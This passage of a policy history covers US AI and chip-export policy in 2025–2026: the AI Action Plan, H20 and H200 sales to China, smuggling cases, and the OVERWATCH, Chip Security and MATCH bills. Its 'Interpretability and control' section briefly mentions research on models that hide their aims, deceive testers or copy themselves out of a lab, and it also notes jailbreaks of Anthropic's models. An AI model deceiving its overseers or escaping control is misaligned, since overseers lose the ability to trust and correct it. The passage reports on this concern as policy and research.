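The location checks are the most novel. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, had asked for a study of a method based on delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

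greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere farther north. A slow reply proves much less, since the connection may be bad. The method also does not prevent remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass the check.

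Anthropic and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had also asked for controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay just under the 2023 limits. The plan includes no H20 controls, and that month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China. The White House also did not take up Anthropic's request for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), although it was giving the bureau more to enforce.

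### Lab security and federal testing

The plan makes only one recommendation on the security of AI laboratories, that defense, homeland security and intelligence officials work with leading developers to protect them from hackers and insiders. It says more about data centers for military and intelligence work, calling for new technical standards strong enough to stop "the most determined and capable nation-state actors," roughly RAND's fifth security level. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had wanted standards at RAND's top two levels for model weights in general. A company that trains a model commercially can ignore the government's standards until it sells to an agency that requires them, and by then a spy may already have copied the weights.

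The White House also told intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI projects, as Anthropic had asked, and to compare regularly how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. Chilukuri thought this filled a major gap, because the intelligence agencies usually study other countries, the Commerce Department studies American industry, and hardly anyone combines the two. Regular comparisons would help guard against another false alarm like the missile gap, provided the budgets of the agencies making them did not depend on the results.

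Safety advocates gained most on testing. Anthropic had asked Trump to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the testing office that Biden had set up in the Commerce Department. OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact for companies. In June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the plan assigned it to test how useful advanced models are for cyberattacks and for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

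The White House justified these tests by arguing that American models are the most advanced, so the dangers found in them show what adversaries will soon have. By this reasoning, even a hawk who cares only about China has a reason to examine American models. But the tests were to take place "in partnership" with developers, and nothing in the plan stops a company from releasing a model that does badly on them. Anthropic had gone further, writing that developers should eventually have to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

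CAISI was also to check Chinese models for censorship and for hidden backdoors, the latter at OpenAI's request. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), by CNAS researchers, had proposed that the government also help remove censorship from Chinese open models, but the White House plan called only for publishing test results.

### Interpretability and control

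One page of the plan resembles what an AI safety lab might write. "The inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," the White House wrote, adding that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer. It proposed a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within set limits), and robustness (making a model hard to trick).

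Safety researchers want this work mainly because a capable model might hide its aims. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had listed research on deceptive models and on preventing a model from copying itself out of a laboratory. The White House instead argued that military commanders can't rely on unpredictable AI when lives are at stake. The AI commission had made the same argument in 2021. The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of human control. It uses a model's "alignment" to mean agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

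The military and safety advocates have different reasons, but the difference may not matter at first, because a tool that shows why a model picked the wrong target could also show that a model is deceiving its testers. But a program justified by battlefield reliability could end once models seem reliable enough, while the problem that concerns safety advocates gets harder as models improve. The military's interest in reliability also has limits, as Hegseth's list of "blockers" showed six months later.

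### Who got what

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's own submission. Many do match it, but that doesn't show that Anthropic persuaded anyone. OpenAI and the Institute for Progress also wanted federal testing, and officials may have intended to keep it anyway.

OpenAI wanted the plan to state that developers may train models on copyrighted work, but it does not. The plan also omits two things Chilukuri and colleagues had asked for, more foreign AI talent and regular talks with China on AI security. Immigration politics probably explains the omission of foreign talent better than the race does, since so many of the top researchers in American institutions come from abroad.

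Location checks won the broadest praise. Members of both parties in both houses of Congress applauded them, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Some were already trying to make them compulsory through the Chip Security Act, and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety cited the plan in its campaign for the bill. Anthropic praised the testing and security measures but still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring developers to disclose how they build their models. Hawks and safety advocates therefore had much the same complaint, that the White House had endorsed their ideas without making them binding on any company.

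### What the administration carried out

The best public record is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which checked 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. The administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and started work on nine. For the other 33, the reviewers could find no public evidence either way. The main measures had reached very different stages:

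| Measure | Done by late August 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Order linking federal grants to state laws; Justice Department task force to challenge them | National standard from Congress |
| Permits and power | Fast-track review for two data-center projects; $1.9 billion offered for transmission lines | Finished data centers or added power due to the plan |
| Exports | Program open, with 78 applications | Any named package or committed financing |
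| Chip controls | Officials exploring location checks | Major changes to controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Security | Draft guidance for AI data centers; order for a plan for high-security computing | Final standards |
| Model testing | Published tests of three Chinese companies' models | Evidence that agencies use the results |

The Wilson Center found most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something, and least where the recommendation required construction, money from Congress or a deal with a foreign government. For example, the Commerce Department published a request for comments in October 2025 on what the export packages should contain (Federal Register, 2025), but ten months later it had not chosen a package. Diplomacy had moved faster, and 35 countries signed an American statement on AI opportunities at a summit in June 2026.

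The slow progress on chip controls is harder to excuse, because BIS can change its own rules without waiting for construction or funding. In August 2025 Kratsios told Bloomberg Television that he had not personally discussed location tracking with Nvidia or AMD, according to The Spokesman-Review. Nvidia had just announced that its chips contained no "backdoors." That December the administration approved sales of the stronger H200 to China, before it had any way to check where chips ended up. The Wilson Center's review also lists no results from the interpretability and control program, though some of that work may be secret or too recent to report.

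After August the government did more against Chinese models than against chip smuggling. It issued the advisory on distillation in September and the DeepSeek order in October. Both fit the plan's aims, although the plan had recommended neither.

The biggest departure from the plan concerned American models. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judge that the plan's stress on security "seems prescient" after large advances in AI hacking, but that the White House's response has strayed from the plan and unsettled the market. In June 2026 Anthropic's partners reported jailbreaks that got around its models' safeguards, and the administration responded with an export control on the models. The plan provided for tests but had no procedure for dealing with a model found to be dangerous after it went on sale, so officials used powers meant for keeping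 technology from China.

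## 2025–2026: the dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better enforcement of the chip controls but did not specify which chips American companies could sell to China. Officials who all wanted to beat China disagreed about this. Some favored denial, withholding advanced chips so that Chinese developers would have less compute. Others favored dependence, selling China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology. The Trump administration started with denial and switched to dependence within months. Congress then tried to restore denial, while the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chips.

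### The case for dependence

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Sacks and his allies thought strict export controls had backfired by giving the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon customers that Nvidia would otherwise have served.

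The argument depends on software as much as on chips. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to switch to Huawei. If they never switch, Huawei loses the revenue and customer complaints it needs to improve, while Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on designing its next chip. Jensen Huang often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that the United States should want them building on American technology.

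Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put this more bluntly on television in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025).

### The case for denial

Opponents of the sales point to China's chip shortage. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called it "the central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. At a conference in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world within five years, mainly because they lacked compute. If that is right, every chip Nvidia sells to China eases China's biggest constraint.

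Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, likewise assumes that any compute China buys for civilian use will also serve its military. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told the same Hudson Institute audience that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons," according to his office's *JUST IN* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared the sales to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, in testimony quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP also opposes selling China the most advanced chips.

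Supporters of denying Nvidia chips to China also think China would not stay dependent on them. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's chip industry association, said in January 2026 that buying Nvidia's chips would not weaken China's determination to make its own. "The purpose of importing is to catch up better," he told state media.

Wei may have been talking tough for a domestic audience, but his remark points to a weakness in the case for dependence. A supplier has leverage over a customer only if it can threaten to stop supplying. Nvidia's chips keep working for years after delivery, so a cutoff would hurt Chinese developers slowly, and they could use the chips they already had to prepare for it. Denial has a weakness too, because it leaves Chinese companies no choice but to buy from Huawei.

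### The H20, April to August 2025

The first dispute was over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Huang lobbied Trump in person, and in July the administration agreed to let sales resume.

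Former officials from Trump's first term and other security experts wrote to Lutnick in protest, calling the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. The H20's fast memory makes it well suited to running finished models, and they were more worried about China using it for that than for training.

In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Lawyers doubted that the deal was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging a fee for a license. Hawks objected that taking a share of the sales gave the government a reason to approve more of them.

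Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials because it recalled how foreign powers forced opium on China in the nineteenth century. They told companies to avoid the H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips more broadly, according to Phenomenal World. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the US government's 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

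### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Banks and Elizabeth Warren tried to limit sales without banning them. Their GAIN AI Act would have given American customers a right of first refusal, barring companies from exporting advanced chips to China while Americans were still waiting for them. Nvidia replied that this problem did not exist because it never made American customers wait in order to serve foreign ones. The Senate included the bill in its version of the 2026 defense act, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025 after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

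On December 8, while that defense act was going through Congress, Trump approved sales of the H200 but kept the ban on Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. The H200's total processing performance (TPP), the number the government uses to rate chips, is almost seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the terms in January 2026. It would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers screened out military users. The government replaced the revenue share with a 25 percent tariff. Taiwanese factories make the chips, and routing them through the United States on their way to China let the government tax them as imports. Critics questioned the legality of this arrangement too.

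Banks's office says the core principles of GAIN went into the rule, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). But the rule's limit of half of American sales is a loose version of his proposal, because it lets Nvidia ship chips to China even if American buyers are still waiting for theirs.

Chris McGuire, the former US official who compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's, thought the rule showed that no policy on selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security." Two CNAS researchers, Janet Egan and James Sanders, pointed out that a buyer could move chips once they were inside China, where American inspectors can't easily track them. The Pentagon lists Tencent, one of the approved buyers, as a Chinese military company. Nvidia says the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips.

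### How little Nvidia sold

The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Nvidia received licenses in May 2026. On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the number of chips shipped was "trivial," according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, though each could buy up to 100,000. These sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue that quarter, and *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company forecast none for the next.

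In November Colette Kress, standing in as Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is about 90,000 H200s at an assumed price of $27,000 each.

Khawam reports that the January limit would have allowed nearly 900,000, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, counted in H200 equivalents. A rough calculation, which leaves out smuggled and rented chips, compares the two outcomes:

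| H200s sold to China | China's total new supply | American share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450,000 | 0% |
| About 90,000, near the actual figure | 540,000 | 17% |
| 900,000, the limit | 1,350,000 | 67% |

At the limit, American chips would supply two-thirds of China's new computing power, but China would also have three times as much new computing power as it would without them. The central difficulty with dependence as a strategy against China is that sales large enough to create real reliance would also relieve the shortage. Sales of 90,000 chips do little to create reliance or relieve the shortage.

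Beijing did at least as much as Washington to keep sales low. After Trump approved the sales, it held emergency meetings and told large companies to pause their orders. It later granted conditional approvals, reportedly requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as well. McGuire considered this a negotiating tactic to get better chips, since Chinese companies clearly needed more compute. Beijing may instead have accepted Sacks's theory and wanted to keep Huawei from losing its customers. Either way, China can't become dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let companies buy them.

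### Smuggling

Smugglers, meanwhile, were supplying China without licenses. Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market in restricted AI chips at $1 billion. The Justice Department's largest cases involve several routes:

- Malaysia and Thailand: in November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's A100s to China through these countries. They allegedly used a front company that claimed to deal in real estate. Agents stopped two more shipments, of 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.
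- False labels: in December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by falsifying shipping papers. They accused others in the same investigation of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before the chips left American warehouses.
- Taiwan and Southeast Asia: in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, including its co-founder Wally Liaw. They said a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as a cover for Chinese customers. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

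Prosecutors announced the Texas case on December 8, 2025, the day Trump approved licensed exports to China of the H200, one of the chips in Hsu's scheme.

Both sides can use these cases. Supporters of dependence can say that China gets the chips anyway, so Nvidia might as well be paid openly. But legal H200 sales would not remove the demand for smuggled Blackwells, which Trump still refuses to let Nvidia sell to China. The cases also involve far fewer chips than the January rule would have allowed. At $27,000 each, $160 million buys about 6,000 chips. If prosecutors prove the Super Micro case, it would suggest that the real total is much larger than the earlier cases implied, since one supposed customer bought about as much as Nvidia legally sold to China in 2026.

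### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Ten days after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, modeled on the law that Congress has used since 1976 to review arms sales. Under the original text, BIS would have to send Congress each application to sell advanced chips to China or another adversary at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

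The original bill also closed the gap that Nvidia had used for the H20. BIS's TPP test doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so Mast added a limit on that. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers any data-center chip that can move at least 1,400 gigabytes a second to and from memory, which includes the H20 at 4,000.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher version on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. It divided chips into two groups:

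- H200-class chips: BIS could license them after the 30-day review.
- Blackwell-class chips: BIS would have to refuse every application, with no exception for emergencies. The same would apply to any new chip that met the lower H200-class limits on arithmetic and was first marketed after January 1, 2026, so Nvidia could not design another chip to fit between the two groups.

The committee's version would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. In return, it would let American cloud companies that met security standards put chips in friendly countries without a license for each shipment, as long as they kept control of the chips.

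Congress would find it hard to block a sale. The president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking one would usually take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam explains that Congress influences arms sales mainly through private talks, in which committee leaders raise objections before the formal notice. Those talks depend on the administration's willingness to cooperate, and the Trump administration opposed the bill. The review would still force officials to defend each sale in public. The ban on Blackwells is stronger because Congress would not have to vote against each sale. The Commerce Department could change which chips the ban covers starting two years after the strategy reached Congress, but only after consulting Congress and getting other agencies' approval.

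One section of the original bill would have tested the case for dependence by requiring the director of national intelligence to determine whether China would cut back its own chip program if it could buy American chips. Sacks assumed that sales would at least slow that program, and Wei said they would not. An intelligence estimate might be wrong, as the missile-gap estimates were, but neither side had offered Congress a better one.

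### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, grew out of the House Select Committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling*. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced it in the House that May, and Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The first House text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on every advanced chip before export. It also required companies to report diverted chips.

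The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. By June the text had become much less strict. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered to the House defense bill, gives the Commerce Department a year to write the rule and requires it to consult industry first. A seller could comply by using an electronic check that times the chip's reply to a server, by having an inspector count the chips in person, or by having an American company that runs the data center vouch for them. The department could not use the bill to demand a "kill switch" or changes to hardware, and the rule would not apply to chips inside the United States. The department could require reports when checks fail, but would not have to.

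### The MATCH Act

China can also reduce its dependence by making more chips, which the MATCH Act is meant to prevent. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in April 2026 with Jim Risch of Idaho and two Democrats, Chuck Schumer of New York and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, but it still uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make its best chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the main supplier. The machines need constant maintenance by engineers from the companies that built them. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers aren't allowed to service restricted equipment in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are.

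The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would impose its own on any foreign machine that contained American parts, software or technology, much as it did when it cut Huawei off from TSMC. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC, whose plants would lose access to new equipment and servicing. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects the loss of servicing to make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

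Those who want China to depend on American chips have reason to like this bill, because China would need Nvidia's chips more if it could not make its own. The objections come mainly from allies. The Dutch government opposes the bill on ASML's behalf. The threat of American controls also gives foreign toolmakers a reason to stop using American parts, which would make them harder for Washington to control in future.

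### Into the Senate defense bill

In July 2026, senators agreed to put all three bills into their version of the defense act for 2027. Congress had used the annual defense act this way before. The act for fiscal year 1999 took control of satellite exports away from the Commerce Department because of concerns about technology reaching China.

The Senate's version of OVERWATCH looks milder than the House committee's. Banks says it would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months and forbid blanket approvals. For weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply or let unauthorized users rent the chips remotely. His summary does not mention a congressional power to block a sale. He says the bill would write Trump's own policy into law. That is accurate for Blackwells, and describing the bill this way may have made it easier for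 Republicans to support.

China's embassy in Washington responded that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, but the Senate's version stalled until after the November elections, which gave opponents several more months to lobby.

### Who lobbied for what

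Support for the chip bills comes from both parties and from groups with little else in common. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists three groups supporting OVERWATCH: FDD Action, the conservative economic think tank American Compass, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Anthropic also supports restricting chip sales to China, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

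Commercial interests explain part of this. Nvidia and AMD earn money from Chinese customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. But OpenAI and Google compete with them too, and both belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which led a joint letter against the Chip Security and MATCH Acts in September. Google's position may be easier to explain than OpenAI's because Google also designs AI chips.

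The White House was also divided. Lutnick defended the strict conditions on H200 sales and told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them. Sacks attacked OVERWATCH, and he wrote "Correct" when he reposted a social media message calling it an assault on the president's authority.

Just before the committee vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked Mast's bill within two days. They used similar phrases, and two made the same typing error, writing "AI" with a lowercase L. Several claimed the bill would let the House Democratic leader approve chip sales to China, although a Republican had written it and it gave no single member that power. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but did not establish who paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any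 connection. The campaign persuaded almost no one on the committee.

### Would location checks drive buyers away?

The industry groups mainly object that the Chip Security Act would make foreign customers stop trusting American chips. They wrote in their letter that "merely creating the impression" of greater government control does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

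Critics who say chip tracking would drive away foreign buyers have one good example. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. But Beijing wanted its companies to buy Huawei's chips anyway, and the bill is supposed to keep the chips out of China. Buyers in places such as Germany, India or the Gulf states would be a better test. They have few alternatives, because Huawei can't make enough chips for China, let alone for them. AMD, the obvious second choice, would have to follow the same rule.

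Nvidia's conduct also weakens the objection. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built software that customers can install to check where their chips are. Installing it is voluntary, and customers may accept checks from a supplier that they would resent from a foreign government. Still, Nvidia is unlikely to have offered the software if the idea of location checks repelled buyers.

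The fear of government control has some basis. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed foreign customers how suddenly Washington could act. A location check does not let anyone turn off a chip, but a buyer might worry that a later rule would allow that. That is a reason to keep the House text's limit on kill switches in the final law, and to be careful with Cotton's Senate version, which Roll Call describes as requiring tracking on the chips themselves. Some governments would probably complain, as the industry predicts, but its prediction that many customers would leave is probably wrong while American chips are so far ahead. That could change if Huawei begins to export in quantity, and the House text lets the Commerce Department waive the rule in that case.

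The gentler House text may have the opposite problem of failing to catch smugglers. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the accused filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers so that inspectors would think the real ones had never left. An inspector who counts boxes under the House text could make the same mistake. A dummy server can't send the signed reply that a real chip can, so the electronic check, which the industry likes least, is the most likely to have exposed that scheme.

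## 2026: one race argument, two party programs

Americans who wanted to beat China disagreed about whether to sell it chips. In 2026, members of Congress who shared that goal also disagreed about much of the rest of AI policy. Republicans mostly cited the race to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more power plants, while Democrats mostly cited it to attack the Trump administration's chip sales.

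At a House Ways and Means subcommittee hearing that January, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace," according to Roll Call. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and asked what strategies they had.

### Coal plants and chip sales

Later that month Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China." His committee was working on a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals, which chipmakers need. Guthrie had made a similar argument for faster broadband permits in September 2025, when he compared how quickly the two countries built high-speed rail. He added that he didn't want to do everything China does.

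Jake Ellzey of Texas told a Small Business subcommittee that "advanced energy solutions" for data centers would keep the United States competitive. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wanted more American coal. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China was building new coal plants and that America was therefore "on the precipice of losing the AI race."

Barr is right that data centers need electricity, but gas, nuclear or solar plants could supply it as well as coal plants, and his state mines coal. A week later he was one of two committee members to vote against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Whatever his reasons, his belief that America was about to lose the race did not persuade him to support it.

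Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said there was an "overwhelming consensus" that America must lead. He concluded that the administration was "ceding our advantages" by allowing chip sales and by using export controls as leverage in tariff talks.

The two programs overlap. Republican hawks such as Brian Mast and Jim Banks also use the race to argue for chip controls. At a Senate Banking hearing in June, Banks said the leading nation in AI would "set the terms of the world's economy" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Some Democrats, such as Sam Liccardo, use the race to argue against limits on data centers.

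Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who has written about the chip bills, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the race to "unlock" other policies, from overriding state laws to export controls. He wanted people to judge each policy on its merits. That means asking what holds each country back. Chinese developers say they lack chips, while American ones often wait for power and grid connections. Given that evidence, a member of Congress could reasonably support both chip controls and faster permits. The evidence has much less bearing on whether developers should have to test their models.

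### The Coons–Cotton resolution

On November 6, 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. It had three sponsors from each party, including the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen and the Republicans Dave McCormick and Roger Wicker, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025). Coons said that American "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race," then listed Chinese weapons and cyberattacks as the dangers.

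In most of the eight clauses of *S. Res. 490* (2025), the U.S. Senate would affirm, commend or emphasize something. It would call American primacy in AI a "national imperative," praise the AI Action Plan, and applaud efforts to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It would favor exports to allies and more investment in energy. In the clause closest to a policy, it would ask the government to make sure that American companies get the best chips before Chinese buyers do, which was the idea behind the GAIN AI Act.

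The resolution binds no one, because a simple resolution states the opinion of one chamber and never becomes law. The Senate had not adopted it by June 2026, when BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, still listed its last action as referral to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day Coons introduced it.

The resolution is also vague about which chips to keep from China, a question that soon divided hawks. It supports restricting "the most sophisticated chips" without naming any chip or setting a performance limit. A few days before its introduction, President Trump had said in a television interview that he would not let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). When he approved sales of the H200 a month later but kept the ban on Blackwells, one sponsor could have defended him by citing "the most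 sophisticated chips," and another could have criticized him by citing the resolution's praise for denying China "advanced chips." The text doesn't mention safety testing, liability or any other duty for American developers, which probably made it easier for six senators to agree on it.

### How the parties voted

A senator risks little by sponsoring a resolution, so votes on bills are better evidence. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let BIS control foreigners' use of American chips over the internet. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026) shows that about 190 Republicans voted on each of two other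 bills taken up alongside the remote-access bill, so roughly one in nine opposed it.

In 2022, only about one House Republican in nine supported the CHIPS and Science Act. One likely reason for the difference is that export controls need no large subsidies.

| Measure, 2026 | Vote | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, full House | 369–22 | 22 Republicans |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House Foreign Affairs | 42–2 | 2 Republicans |
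| Report on China's AI capabilities, House Foreign Affairs | 47–0 | Nobody |
| Chip Security Act, House Foreign Affairs | 42–0 | Nobody |

Rich McCormick of Georgia joined Barr in voting against AI OVERWATCH, and a third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present," according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Democrats on the committee backed the bill after it gained a two-year ban on Blackwell sales.

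These totals probably overstate the agreement. The House passed the remote-access bill under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and that leaders usually reserve for bills they expect to pass easily. A committee member can also vote for a bill without expecting it to reach the floor. When the committee approved AI OVERWATCH, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who would help decide whether the full House voted on it, had taken no position. Still, members had a reason to vote no, since the White House's AI adviser was attacking the bill.

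Bills on the dangers of AI at home have not won comparable majorities, though some have sponsors from both parties. Besides his testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, Josh Hawley introduced a bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin that would let people sue AI developers over harmful products. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, by contrast proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models worked.

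The Senate version of AI OVERWATCH began with three sponsors from each party, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Sponsor counts are a rough measure of bipartisan support, because senators often recruit co-sponsors in pairs to make a bill look balanced. But the chip bill brought together Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton, who disagree on most other issues, while the bills on testing and liability relied on one unusual Republican.

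Other domestic AI bills with sponsors from both parties deal with narrower harms. A tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes one on AI scams and one that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated material in their publications. In June, the House Science Committee approved a broader bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the federal AI testing office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration's plans for competing with China already included that office.

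### What voters say

The newest poll is the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted from November 4 to 12, just after the midterm elections. Asked about trade policy on chips, 64 percent of respondents wanted the priority to be preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24 percent preferred letting American companies sell their technology abroad. Fifty-seven percent supported strict government limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 percent opposed them.

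According to IANS, Banks told a defense forum in December that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. His figure matches the survey's first question, which was about priorities and mentioned a military threat. The figure for the second question, which is closer to his claim, was 57 percent. The survey's advisers include people from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Center for a New American Security and the Hudson Institute, whose analysts often argue for a harder line on China.

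A poll by American Compass (2026), which wants to ban advanced chip sales to China, covers the AI race and chip sales separately. YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters between May 1 and 5. Half considered winning the AI race with China very or somewhat important, but the share was 64 percent among Republicans and 39 percent among Democrats. Among Democrats, 35 percent chose the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress." They did not necessarily want AI development to slow down, since the answer describes progress as good for everyone.

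Voters were closer together on chips. After hearing arguments on each side and a compromise, 67 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China. Most of the rest would allow sales of older chips only, while 12 percent of Democrats and about 4 percent of Republicans would allow sales of the best ones.

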